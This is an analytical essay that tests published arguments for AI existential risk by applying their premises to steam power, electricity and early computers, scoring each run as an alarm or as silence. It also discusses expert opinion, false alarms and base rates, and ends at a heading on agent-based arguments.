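# Testing AI risk arguments by running them against past technologies

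## What it means to test a risk argument on the past

Several arguments hold that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Some rest on features that many technologies share, such as great power, rapid change or competition among developers. Others rest on AI systems pursuing goals of their own. The catastrophe has not happened, so nobody can check these arguments against it. But anyone can put an older technology in the place of AI and ask whether the premises would have held for it. This procedure, called retrodiction, involves applying an argument to a past case, using only what people knew then, and comparing the conclusion with what happened.

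Both sides of the AI dispute already appeal to history, though seldom with that much care. Sceptics cite past fears about technology. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* compares Elon Musk's remark that AI is "summoning the demon" with an Ohio school board's claim that the steam railway was a device of Satan, and with the preaching of Baltimore clergy against the telegraph. James A. Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, though he exempts the fear of nuclear war. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng has praised Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old newspaper alarms about electricity, bicycles and radio, and wondered whether today's statements about extinction will end up there too. The pseudonymous blogger algon33, in *The doomers were right*, notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer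 of deep learning, compared fears about AI with fears about coffee.

Defenders prefer a story about someone who dismissed a danger. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that hopes of drawing power from atoms were "moonshine". Two days later, the Ashburton Guardian in New Zealand reported the remark in *Splitting the Atom* (1933). By the usual account, the physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a London street on September 12 when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing two neutrons that each split another atom, though historians dispute the exact day. Wattenberg (1993) recounts in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* that Enrico Fermi had a self-sustaining nuclear reactor running in Chicago nine years after Rutherford's speech.

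The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the episode in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) to argue against colleagues who thought superintelligent machines were impossible or centuries away. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, continues the story. Fermi's first response to Szilard's idea was "Nuts!", by which he meant a chance of about 10 percent, and his colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if we may die of it. The page concludes that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change, not that every remote possibility deserves worry.

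### Why one example settles nothing

Scott Alexander criticized both kinds of story in a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He began with the coffee argument: people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe. He compared it to a parody of the same form: someone once thought that halibut were not fish, that person was wrong, so AI is a kind of fish. Alexander could not find anything that made the coffee argument better than the halibut one.

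He then turned to an argument from his own side, the Rutherford story. In its simplest form, the argument is that people were wrong to call nuclear chain reactions impossible, so they may be wrong to call superintelligent AI impossible. It has the same form as the coffee argument but supports the opposite side.

Alexander looked for a charitable reading that would save either argument. An example might serve as an existence proof, but then it refutes only people who are completely certain, and there are few of those. Or it might remind listeners of a long list of similar cases, in which case somebody has to show that this list is longer than the list of opposite cases. Groundless panics, such as the one over violent video games, would have to outnumber dangers people worried about too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Failed claims of impossibility would likewise have to outnumber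 correct ones, such as the claim that perpetual motion is impossible. Alexander doubts that anyone has done this counting, or could. Finally, the example might count as one small piece of evidence among many, with a weight that depends on how the speaker found it. Someone who went looking for a groundless fear was bound to find one, so that example is almost no evidence, while a case drawn at random would be slightly better evidence.

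This is slightly unfair to Russell, who wrote in the same piece that the episode proves nothing about AI. He only wanted to counter the view that the chance is zero, and a single example is enough for that. It can't establish whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million.

The short version of the story also leaves out important context. The physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons. He was right that such a beam was a hopeless way to get energy. Szilard's idea used neutrons, which carry no charge, so the nucleus does not repel them electrically. The historian John Jenkin even argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and played the prospect down because he feared it could lead to a weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous blunder was not an honest forecast.

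### Alarms, misses and discriminating power

A useful test needs many cases and terms for its possible results. An existential risk, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom wrote that a world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Many people use the term more loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides switch between "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme", and proposed keeping "existential" for extinction alone. Bostrom's broader definition suits a test of AI arguments better, since some of them are about humans surviving but permanently losing power.

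An argument produces an alarm about a technology when its premises hold for that technology and so imply that it poses an existential risk. Each test has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the argument produces an alarm and whether the technology actually posed an existential risk.

| | The technology was dangerous | The technology was safe |
|---|---|---|
| The argument raises an alarm | Hit: the smoke detector sounds and the kitchen is on fire | False alarm: the detector sounds at burnt toast |
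| The argument raises no alarm | Miss: the kitchen burns and the detector stays quiet | Correct silence: no fire, no noise |

"Dangerous" in the table means dangerous in the way the argument describes. An argument that a machine would end humanity would still count as a false alarm if the machine killed thousands of its operators but humanity survived.

Suppose that over its lifetime a smoke detector is exposed to four fires and 200 smoky dinners, and sounds for all of the fires and 40 of the dinners. Forty of its 44 alarms are false, but an alarm is still a good reason to go and look, because the detector responds to every fire and to only one smoky dinner in five. Now suppose a fault makes it sound whenever anyone cooks. It still catches all four fires, but it also sounds for all 200 dinners, so an alarm no longer helps the household tell a fire from a smoky dinner.

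Only the working detector has discriminating power. An argument's discriminating power is how much more likely it is to raise an alarm about a dangerous technology than about a safe one, as measured by the likelihood ratio. The share of alarms that turn out false also depends on the base rate, which is how common fires, or dangerous technologies, are. A sceptic who shows that most alarms about technology were false has therefore not yet shown that they were worthless.

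Evolutionary medicine gives a reason to tolerate a detector that often raises false alarms. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains anxiety, pain and vomiting as defences that do little harm when they misfire and may save a life when they do not. A well-adjusted body should therefore give many false alarms. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe how far they outnumbered the true ones in his calculations. Someone could defend frequent warnings about technology in the same way, but only if the warnings do little harm, and Lewis expects laws born of exaggerated fear to stifle economies. The principle also helps only with choosing the threshold for an alarm, not with making the detector better at telling fire from cooking. Nesse notes that a system with better information can give fewer false alarms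 and stay just as safe.

### The warners' record and the argument's verdict

Pessimists Archive documents alarms that people raised about past technologies. How those warnings turned out is a separate question from what today's argument would have implied about a past technology, and the two can have completely different answers. Much of the disagreement over history comes from treating them as one question.

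The record of past warnings is more mixed than either side suggests. Few of the fears that sceptics cite concerned the end of humanity. Fortune (2024) quotes an 1889 *New York Tribune* article that called electric wires "a fearful source of death", meaning electrocution, and DW reports that early railway travellers worried about "railway sickness". Many narrower predictions came true, and algon33 observes that machines did put textile workers out of work and coffee houses did breed revolutionaries. Komninou (2026), in *We've Been Here Before*, presents Socrates' complaint that writing would erode memory as a forerunner of worries about AI, and concedes that he was not entirely wrong. But Bostrom grants that history is full of false predictions of imminent doom, some of which looked scientific, such as those of the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome in the early 1970s.

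Even if every past warning about a technology had been wrong, that would not settle whether an AI risk argument fails the test, because the people who gave those warnings reasoned differently. The Baltimore clergy objected to the telegraph because they believed messages sent by spark must be the devil's work. No argument about AI relies on that premise, so the clergy's mistake is not evidence against any of them.

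An argument can also raise a false alarm about a technology that nobody feared. One toy argument is that any technology that spreads faster than governments can regulate it will end in irreversible catastrophe. If a harmless invention swept the world in a decade and met that premise, the argument would wrongly predict catastrophe. Someone testing the argument would record a false alarm, even though a historian of panics would have nothing to record. Defenders of the AI arguments sometimes point out that no serious person predicted human extinction by railway. That is a point about what Victorians believed, and it leaves open whether the defenders' own premises would have applied to the railway.

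A sound argument can also produce a run of failed warnings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient keeps raising the dose of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may be unsafe, then 250, then 500, and each time the patient is fine. At 1,000 the patient dies. The doctor reasoned correctly throughout that every drug is toxic at some dose and that nobody knew the dose for this one.

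How much credibility people should lose for warning of a disaster that doesn't happen depends on how strong their warnings were. Suppose one theory puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent per step, a rival puts it at zero, and we start out considering the two theories equally likely. After three safe steps, the first theory's probability has fallen only from 50 to 48.5 percent. Someone who had announced a 90 percent chance each time would have almost no credibility left. Alexander applies the doctor's case to AI by assuming that AI must become dangerous at some level of capability. That is plausible for his examples, hacking and help to terrorists, but it is the point in dispute for existential danger. Without that assumption, repeated warnings about AI look more like those of another of his characters, who predicts a dictatorship before every election.

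When listeners cannot judge an argument, they have to decide whether to trust the people making it, and the record of people who gave similar warnings in the past is relevant to that decision. Much of the public exchange is about this question of trust. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who attributed the fear of every new technology to ignorance of its effects. Russell replied with a list of people who had raised concerns about AI and could hardly be called ignorant of it, among them Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky. His reply is fair, but it concerns only the credentials of the people giving the warnings.

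### The rules of a fair run

Retrodiction is easy to rig, often without meaning to, because the tester already knows the ending.

The tester must first fix the argument's wording by writing out the premises with a blank in place of "AI". The tester then fills the blank with one technology after another and changes nothing else. When this produces a false alarm, a defender of the argument will want to add a premise, for instance that the technology must be able to act on its own. The new premise may improve the argument, but it also makes it a different argument, which has to be tested again on every case, including any dangerous technology that it may now miss. Sceptics can also cheat by restating an argument so loosely that it amounts to "powerful things are dangerous", which produces false alarms that the original wording would not have.

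The premises must also be judged by what people knew at the time. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once one knows it, makes this harder because harmless technologies come to look obviously harmless and dangerous ones obviously dangerous. For example, Szilard's 1934 patent application described reactions involving beryllium, carbon and a heavy kind of neutron that nobody had observed, and he did not know which element, if any, would sustain a chain reaction. Fission was not discovered until the end of 1938, so a physicist who read the application in 1934 could reasonably have thought an atomic bomb unlikely.

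The same care applies to Fermi's "Nuts!". Some of his defenders suggest he may have reasoned that the Earth would already have exploded if such cascades were possible. *If Anyone Builds It* gives two replies. The first is that this reasoning led to a false conclusion, which nobody could have known at the time. The second is that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not. A physicist in the 1930s could have made the second reply, so a fair test may use it.

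Finally, the tester says in advance what would count as a hit. No existential catastrophe has ever occurred, as Bostrom notes, so if only extinction counts, every past alarm is false by definition and no argument can pass. If any serious harm counts, almost every alarm is a hit. The fear that coffee houses would destroy the social order could be scored either way, depending on whether a revolution is enough. Lewis lists a 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would kill tens of millions in a short time among the failed prophecies, on the ground that Covid-19 killed 7 million. That is roughly the number of confirmed deaths, but estimates of excess deaths are far higher, and the forecast looks much more accurate against them. A workable standard lies between the extremes, such as whether the mechanism in the argument proved physically possible and came close to operating on a global scale.

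The standard also has to cover dangers that people averted. If a cook hears a smoke detector and puts out a burning pan, a tester who looks only at damage to the house would record a false alarm, even though the fire was real. But if a defender of a risk argument credits warnings every time no harm occurs, no historical case could count against the argument. To count an averted danger as a correct prediction, the defender needs evidence of what would have happened if nobody had acted.

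## The general arguments, run on steam, electricity and computers

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, has written out ten arguments in a form that suits this kind of test. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) presents each one as a short series of claims, followed by objections and, in most cases, the names of people who have discussed it favourably.

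Six of the ten arguments are general arguments, whose premises could hold for any powerful technology. They are based on the size of AI's effects, the speed of change, competition, the lack of a full understanding of how AI systems work, the conflicting values of the people AI would empower, and AI's usefulness for developing other dangerous technologies. Three are agent arguments, which depend on AI systems pursuing their own goals or surpassing humans in competence. The tenth appeals to expert opinion.

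The list also exists as a wiki page, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. As of May 2026, the page had not changed since Young edited it on August 15, 2024, two days after the blog post appeared.

Grace and Young caution that the arguments overlap. Several describe the same catastrophe in different terms, so a reader can't count them as ten separate pieces of evidence. They also had trouble finding people who hold some of the arguments. They name three supporters each for the arguments from clashing values and catastrophic tools, one each for size, speed and competition, and none for the argument that AI systems are black boxes. A false alarm from the argument from size therefore counts against few of the people who have published worries about AI. It still matters, because people use that argument informally when they say that anything as big as AI is bound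 to be dangerous.

### Putting "technology X" in place of AI

Most of the premises are easy to apply to older technologies. One premise of the black-box argument is harder to apply, because it describes how developers made AI systems in 2024, by repeatedly adjusting a random system until it behaved as they wanted. No steam engine was made that way, so a tester who kept the wording could not use the argument to predict danger from any older machine. The premise is there to establish that the makers don't understand the mechanism, which can also be true of an engine.

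The arguments from size and competition don't include a conclusion about existential risk. The argument from size ends with the claim that large impacts raise the chance of large risks, and the argument from competition ends with the claim that AI will intensify competition. To test either argument on a past technology X, we have to add "so X poses an existential risk". The title of the list implies this conclusion, but the premises alone don't support it.

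| Argument | Premises, with X in place of AI |
|---|---|
| Large impacts | (1) X will change human society on a very large scale. (2) Large changes tend to bring a greater chance of large risks. |
| Speed | (1) X will make technology and society change very fast. (2) People need time to choose well, so fast change weakens their control. (3) Events could come to move too fast for human choice to matter. (4) A future that humans do not choose will probably be bad for them. |
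| Competition | (1) Competitors can end up with results that none of them wants. (2) X will make the relevant competitions fiercer. |
| Black boxes | (1) People have mostly understood how their technologies work. (2) The makers of X do not understand its mechanism. (3) Poorly understood systems have more unwanted effects. (4) If X is powerful, those effects may be catastrophic. |
| Clashing values | (1) People who agree about what is good today might, with far more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. (2) X may help some of them get the future they want. |
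| Catastrophic tools | (1) Some technologies other than X would endanger humanity if anyone developed them. (2) X will speed up their development. (3) X will bring them within reach of more people. |

Each run also needs a date, since the tester may use only what people knew at the time. The runs below use 1830 for steam, when the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened; 1890 for electricity, when electric light was spreading through big cities; and 1950 for computers, when only a handful of electronic ones existed.

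### Large impacts: the case of electricity

A well-informed person in 1890 would have accepted the first premise about electricity. The telegraph already connected the continents, cities were replacing their gas lamps, and electric motors looked likely to do the work of steam engines without a boiler on site. The second premise is a rule of thumb that also had historical support. Grace and Young illustrate it with a picture of replicas of Columbus's ships, and his first voyage opened the way to epidemics and conquests that killed a large share of the people of the Americas. Both premises hold, so the argument raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because electricity has since killed many people through shocks and fires but has never come near to ending humanity.

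Grace and Young make the same objection with a present-day example. Continuing to produce electricity around the world has an enormous impact compared with stopping, yet we don't regard electricity producers as an existential risk for that reason. They object that the argument proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would establish something known to be false.

The objection works even though power stations are among the largest sources of carbon dioxide and many people consider them a danger to the planet. Those people are worried about a particular gas with a known effect on the climate. A solar farm that supplies the same city has just as large an impact on life there, and it doesn't worry them. Their concern comes from a specific mechanism, and the argument from large impacts doesn't include one.

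The first premise is also hard to make precise. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) notes that a development looks bigger when we lump more things together. "Electricity" covers the telegraph, the light bulb, the tram and the electric chair, and "AI" similarly groups many things together. Hardly anyone would have expected the light bulb alone to transform society on the scale the premise requires, so a tester can change whether the argument raises an alarm by changing what counts as one technology.

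The same page raises the question of what the impact is being compared with, and for electricity the conclusion about danger depends on the answer. Electricity has a huge impact compared with either switching off every generator tomorrow or a history in which nobody had ever learned to generate it. In the first case, the danger comes from the switching off, because water pumps and hospitals would fail. In the second, nobody can say whether the world without electricity would have been safer.

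Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had already tried a related argument on these technologies in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). The argument is that the future matters most, technology will change it greatly, and AI will probably change it more than other technologies, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future. Garfinkel accepted much of this but not the conclusion. He asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialization go well in a way that would still matter today, and thought it unclear whether he could have done much. The same goes for the early developers of electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel.

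That objection is about whether anyone can steer a large change, not whether the change is dangerous. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted by AI Impacts, answered it by guessing that AI would arrive faster than industry did, which would concentrate power during the transition and make the long-term effects easier to influence. This seems to conflict with the argument from speed, in which rapid change makes control harder. Both could be true if a few people gain control while everyone else loses it.

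### Speed

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* distinguishes several kinds of speed. AI systems might act faster than the people they replace, improve faster than earlier technologies did, produce other inventions faster, or make society change faster. The page illustrates the danger with a car's stopping distance, since perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react.

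At the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, the steam locomotive *Rocket* fatally injured the politician William Huskisson, who failed to get out of its way in time. A witness could have accepted the first two premises that day. Whether the third holds depends on the word "could". If it means only that nobody could rule out events one day moving too fast for human choice, the premise holds and the argument produces an alarm about steam. If it requires some evidence that events are heading that way, the premise fails, because Parliament had to authorize each new railway company by a separate act, and went on doing so for decades.

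Electricity changed factories more slowly than their owners had hoped. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes how owners first replaced the central steam engine with electric power and gained little. They made large gains only after rearranging whole factories around the assembly line and changing how they hired and trained workers, which took 40 years. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, similarly concludes from electricity and the digital computer that such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics very gradually. However, a tester in 1890 would not have known this, and factory owners were then hoping for a quick replacement. By the rules of a fair run, the first premise was therefore plausible at the time, even though it proved wrong about factories.

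A well-known sceptical view of AI is based on this history. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold, in the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, that AI is a "normal" technology akin to electricity, a view they contrast with both utopian and dystopian visions. They don't deny that AI will have large impacts, which Narayanan puts on the scale of the industrial revolution. But he expects the reorganization of work to take decades unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve themselves. So he accepts the premise that AI's effects will be large, but not the premise that they will come quickly. The electrical precedent supports him only to the extent that AI faces the same bottleneck. Electric motors couldn't help redesign factories, but AI systems may be able to help with their own adoption.

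Computers fit the first kind of speed better than any earlier machine, since even the first electronic ones did thousands of additions a second. The loss of control that the argument describes has also happened on a small scale. During the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several percent within minutes, and they recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. These automatic pauses give people back time to think, much like AI Impacts' objection that AI could speed up the detection of problems as well as the problems themselves.

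AI Impacts also concedes that the argument seems to support concern about many technologies, and that "it is unclear that it is predictive" of which ones deserve it. The argument can't be a good guide for these three, because the loose reading supports concern about all of them and the strict reading about none.

### Competition

The first premise of this argument is true whatever X is, so the argument depends on the second. Steam plainly met it. A cotton manufacturer in 1830 who wanted to shorten the working day had to compete with rivals who kept theirs long and could sell more cheaply. Electricity met it too, as rival companies strung their wires above the same New York streets. A tester in 1950 would have had to guess whether computers would meet it, but could have made a good guess. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* describes a scenario in which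 AI tools make products so easy to compare that a firm must have the lowest price to survive, and can no longer afford to treat its workers well. Price-comparison websites already put some of this pressure on firms.

The argument therefore produces an alarm every time, if the tester grants the missing step from harmful competition to existential risk. AI Impacts doesn't grant it, noting that worse competition is not obviously bad enough to threaten humanity and adding, "We do not know of a case where the outcome is that bad." In the cotton mills, Parliament limited working hours by law, which bound all the competitors at once. Competition in weapons is harder to limit, because no parliament has authority over the competing states.

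Garfinkel considered a version of the argument in which competition over AI leads to war between great powers. He found it plausible and badly under-researched, but pointed out that even a war that was mid-sized by historical standards might not affect the distant future. Anyone arguing that there is an existential risk also has to show that the harm would last that long.

### Black boxes

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, say that a powerful technology nobody understands is an unprecedented source of risk. Steam is at least a partial precedent. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first good analysis of how heat can do work, which engineers still mostly ignored in 1830. They knew what the piston and the condenser were for, but had no correct theory of heat. Boilers burst, and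 an explosion aboard the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than a thousand people.

So the argument yields a warning about steam, at least on a generous reading of "do not understand". The warning was right that there would be unwanted effects but wrong about their scale. The argument yields no warning about electricity, because by 1890 physicists had equations that described currents and fields very accurately, even though nobody had yet discovered the electron. It also yields none about the computers of 1950, since their designers had laid out the circuits themselves.

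This argument gives different results for different technologies, so it may at least be informative. Its weakness is the step from accidents to catastrophe. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, it implies that a technology is unusually prone to accidents but gives no indication of how large they will be. They also doubt the first premise, since drug developers often work by trial and error with little idea of how a drug works. This objection matters less, because the first premise serves only to make AI look exceptional, and the other three would work just as well without it.

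A defender could say that the match with steam is too loose, because an engineer in 1830 knew the purpose of every part of an engine, while AI developers do not know what most of the numbers inside their systems do. That difference is real. But if the argument applies only to technologies whose makers understand so little about them, steam is not a test of it, and the defender needs another case.

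### Clashing values

The list illustrates this argument with a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who might agree about policy today. In the longer version on the AI Impacts wiki, unlimited power might lead the utilitarian to fill the world with machines that produce pleasure, the ecologist to return it to nature, and the Christian to build magnificent churches. Each might regard the others' future as a terrible loss.

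Steam satisfies both premises. Railways, steamships and factory-made guns allowed a few industrial states to impose the order they preferred on much of Asia and Africa, and many people there considered the result a catastrophe. Electricity and computers also gave their owners more power to get what they wanted. The argument gives grounds for alarm about all three, and would do the same for literacy, banking or vaccination.

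Grace and Young concede the point more clearly here than anywhere else on the list. One of their objections is that the argument "applies to anything that empowers humans", so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous among the things people want.

The supporters quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* could reply that they all have extreme amounts of power in mind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that human value systems agree within a limited range of familiar cases but diverge when amplified far beyond it. Steam may never have taken anyone out of that range. If the premise requires enough power to remake the world to one person's taste, the argument no longer implies danger from steam, electricity or computers. But then it can't be checked against the past either, because no earlier technology has given anyone that much power.

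### Catastrophic tools

Under this argument, X is dangerous because of what else it will help people build. No scientist in 1830 or 1890 could have named a plausible invention that would threaten all of humanity, so the first premise failed for steam and electricity, and the argument would have given no cause for alarm. In hindsight, electricity may be a less clear case, because the American wartime project to build the atomic bomb used vast amounts of it to separate uranium, though nobody could have known that in 1890.

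By 1950 people could name such an invention, the hydrogen bomb. President Truman announced that January that the United States would continue its work on the bomb, and ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, had already run calculations for it. The first two premises therefore held for computers, but the third did not, because the machines were few, expensive and mostly controlled by governments, so they hardly widened access to anything.

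Whether this argument raises an alarm depends on the version. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* separates several. One rests only on the claim that AI will hasten dangerous inventions, and in 1950 that version would have raised an alarm about computers. Another depends on AI allowing a small group to carry out a destructive project that used to require the willing labour of many people. The computers of 1950 gave little reason to expect that, so this version would have raised no alarm.

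The alarm about computers was partly right, since they helped with the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952. But computers also helped to build radar networks to give warning of an attack. AI Impacts raises the same objection about AI, which might speed up protection as much as danger. It adds that many technologies speed up progress, and that AI is not clearly worse than the others.

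| Argument | Steam, 1830 | Electricity, 1890 | Computers, 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large impacts | Both premises hold: alarm | Both hold: alarm | Both plausible: alarm |
| Speed | Premise 3 holds only on a loose reading: alarm on that reading | Same as steam | Same as steam |
| Competition | Both hold: alarm, if harm can be assumed to reach existential scale | Same as steam | Same as steam |
| Black boxes | Premise 2 partly holds: alarm on a generous reading | Premise 2 fails: no alarm | Premise 2 fails: no alarm |
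| Clashing values | Both hold: alarm | Both hold: alarm | Both hold: alarm |
| Catastrophic tools | Premise 1 fails: no alarm | Premise 1 fails: no alarm | Premises 1 and 2 hold, 3 fails: alarm only in the version about faster invention |

Computers are harder to score than steam or electricity because AI runs on them, so nobody can yet call them safe. If AI does end in catastrophe, an alarm about computers in 1950 will have been correct. Scoring that alarm as false today therefore assumes that AI will not end in catastrophe, which is the question in dispute. A tester can say only that computers without advanced AI have not proved to be an existential risk.

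### Raised risk and certain doom

Defenders can object that all these runs test a stronger claim than the arguments make. According to the list, large impacts only "raise the chance" of large risks, and a forecast that rain has become more likely may still have been sound if the day stays dry. AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* is similarly moderate, judging that the evidence points to a substantial risk but that no single argument for it is conclusive.

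They can add that industrial technology did bring large dangers. Railways carried millions of soldiers to the front in 1914, and factories supplied them with far more shells than earlier armies had. Burning coal began to warm the planet. *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* argues from this record that nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate change are all products of intelligence, so a vast and rapid increase in intelligence should bring more such dangers, and sooner. The essay allows that AI might turn out to favour defence over attack, but considers it hard to be confident of that.

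Climate change is the stronger half of this defence, because some people saw the mechanism early. A caption in the March 1912 issue of *Popular Mechanics*, reprinted by Big Think, put the world's coal consumption at 2 billion tons a year and the resulting carbon dioxide at 7 billion. It predicted that this would warm the earth, perhaps considerably "in a few centuries". The article beside it described any noticeable effect within the next thousand years as highly improbable, so even a reader who knew the mechanism had little idea of the timing.

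It is unclear how much this supports the general arguments. The world wars and climate change are both disasters, but the wars were not existential catastrophes, and most scientists don't expect climate change to be one. The argument from large impacts also includes no mechanism or deadline, so almost any harm that followed from steam in two centuries could count in its favour. The 1912 caption was a much better warning than "steam will have large impacts" because readers could learn from it what to measure.

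The defence also means that we can't use the arguments to distinguish one powerful technology from another. Imagine 1,000 inventions, of which 50 are powerful and 2 are dangerous, both of them among the powerful ones. Suppose an argument raises an alarm about every powerful invention and no others. Before hearing it, we would give a randomly chosen invention a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous. After an alarm, the chance rises to 4 percent, a large and useful change. But if we already know that the invention is powerful, we start at 4 percent and the alarm doesn't change our estimate. Nearly everyone in the dispute over AI, including Narayanan, already agrees that AI is powerful.

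AI Impacts makes much the same point. We can judge by the size of the impact that half an hour is too long to spend choosing a flavour of jam, but this test is much less useful for comparing work on AI with work on better institutions, since the impact of both is large in a vague way. The general arguments can put AI in the same class as electricity and steam, but a defender needs a more specific argument to show that AI is one of the dangerous technologies in that class.

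General features may still matter as part of a more specific argument. The only passage AI Impacts quotes in support of the argument from speed, again by Carlsmith, is about how little time there may be between the first clear warning signs and the arrival of highly capable AI agents. In that passage, speed makes another danger worse by leaving less time to deal with it. False alarms about railways count against the argument that rapid change is enough to cause a catastrophe, but they hardly weaken Carlsmith's argument.

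### What the experts thought about trains and electricity

The tenth argument relies instead on expert opinion. Its first premise is that AI researchers, forecasters, specialists in AI risk and some others are best placed to judge the danger. Its second is that the median members of these groups often estimate a substantial chance of human extinction or a similar loss of control. Grace and Young give a range of 0.4 to 5 percent, while the AI Impacts wiki gives only the higher figure. Some of the evidence comes from a 2023 AI Impacts survey that received 2,778 responses, from about 15 percent of the researchers it reached.

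Testing this argument on the past means asking whether the people who knew most about a technology thought it might end humanity. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo has claimed that people once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. While auditing the charge that AI safety advocates are "crying wolf", a writer worried about AI looked for experts who had expected this.

The audit found that respectable doctors had fears about railways that now seem absurd, but nobody had proposed a way for trains to wipe out humanity. Doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains injured the brain, and that many cases of "railway madness" went unnoticed until the sufferer attacked other passengers. Victorian by-laws assigned "insane persons" to a separate carriage.

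The findings on electricity were similar. The audit found no expert who expected it to destroy the world. New Yorkers were frightened in 1889, after the lineman John Feeks touched what should have been a low-voltage telegraph wire and died in public view, and they demanded that the companies bury their cables. Thomas Edison campaigned against alternating current. The audit judges that he sincerely thought it dangerous to people who might touch it, though he also had money invested in the rival system.

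In two newer cases, laypeople were more alarmed than experts. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that smashes particles together, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists in the relevant fields had examined the idea and agreed there was no danger. The audit likewise found no credible expert who thought civilian nuclear power could end the world, although much of the public feared it more than scientists did.

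The expert-opinion argument raises no alarm in any of the four cases, and that appears to have been correct each time. Of the six general arguments, only the one from catastrophic tools also raises no alarm about steam or electricity. The expert-opinion argument avoids these false alarms because its second premise can fail even when a technology is large, fast and fiercely competitive. Experts can rule out a danger using specific knowledge, such as how much current a wire carries or what happens when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere. The arguments from size, competition and clashing values rely only on features that nearly every powerful technology shares, so such knowledge cannot change their conclusions.

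Still, the audit relied mainly on web searches and a long exchange with an AI chatbot, and it missed a warning from the physicist Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent scientists of the late nineteenth century. Kelvin warned that humanity would suffocate because burning fuel would use up the world's oxygen. *How Will The World End?*, a popular article of the time, reported his estimate that the oxygen would last about 300 years. A ton of fuel needs about three tons of oxygen to burn, and the atmosphere holds practically all the oxygen available. The arithmetic was reasonable, but burning all the coal, oil and gas that people can extract would use up only a small part of the oxygen. Kelvin was talking about fuel rather than locomotives, but steam engines burned a great deal of that fuel, so this was an expert's false warning of extinction from the technology of the age.

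One famous physicist's view doesn't overturn the result, because the argument depends on the median expert. Victorian scientists also discussed extinction freely. Sleigh's *When the sun goes down* describes their predictions of mass poverty once the accessible coal ran out, and perhaps of total extinction as the sun burned out. If they had expected railways to kill everyone, they would probably have mentioned it.

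The comparison is also difficult because today's figures for AI come partly from surveys that ask for a probability, and nobody surveyed the railway engineers of 1830. A researcher who answers "1 percent" might never have written an article about the risk. If someone had asked electrical engineers in 1890 for the chance that their work would end in human extinction, a few might also have given a small number. The absence of published warnings shows that experts weren't alarmed, but not that their median answer would have been below 0.4 percent. The contrast with AI is more reliable where it rests on experts who have warned publicly and at length.

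Experts can also fail to see a danger, as Rutherford did if his "moonshine" remark was sincere. Grace and Young object that, as far as they know, none of the groups consulted about AI has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. When *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader was surprised that expert opinion came out as the least compelling of the ten. Others replied that AI experts had a terrible record, having mostly dismissed the possibility of human-level AI, and that a small change in the wording of a survey question could shift their forecasts by 20 years. One commenter recalled that five years earlier, one could have cited a near-consensus of experts against the risk.

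Another reply in that discussion was that expert opinion isn't what makes AI dangerous, and that the experts had their own reasons for their views. This limits how far the experts' good record on trains and electricity carries over to AI. Past experts were right about those technologies because they knew in detail how the technologies worked. If today's researchers give extinction a 5 percent chance because of something specific they know about AI systems, their opinion deserves similar weight. If they give that answer because AI is big and moving fast, they are repeating the general arguments, and treating their opinion as separate evidence would count those arguments twice.

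## The arguments about powerful agents, run on corporations, states and species

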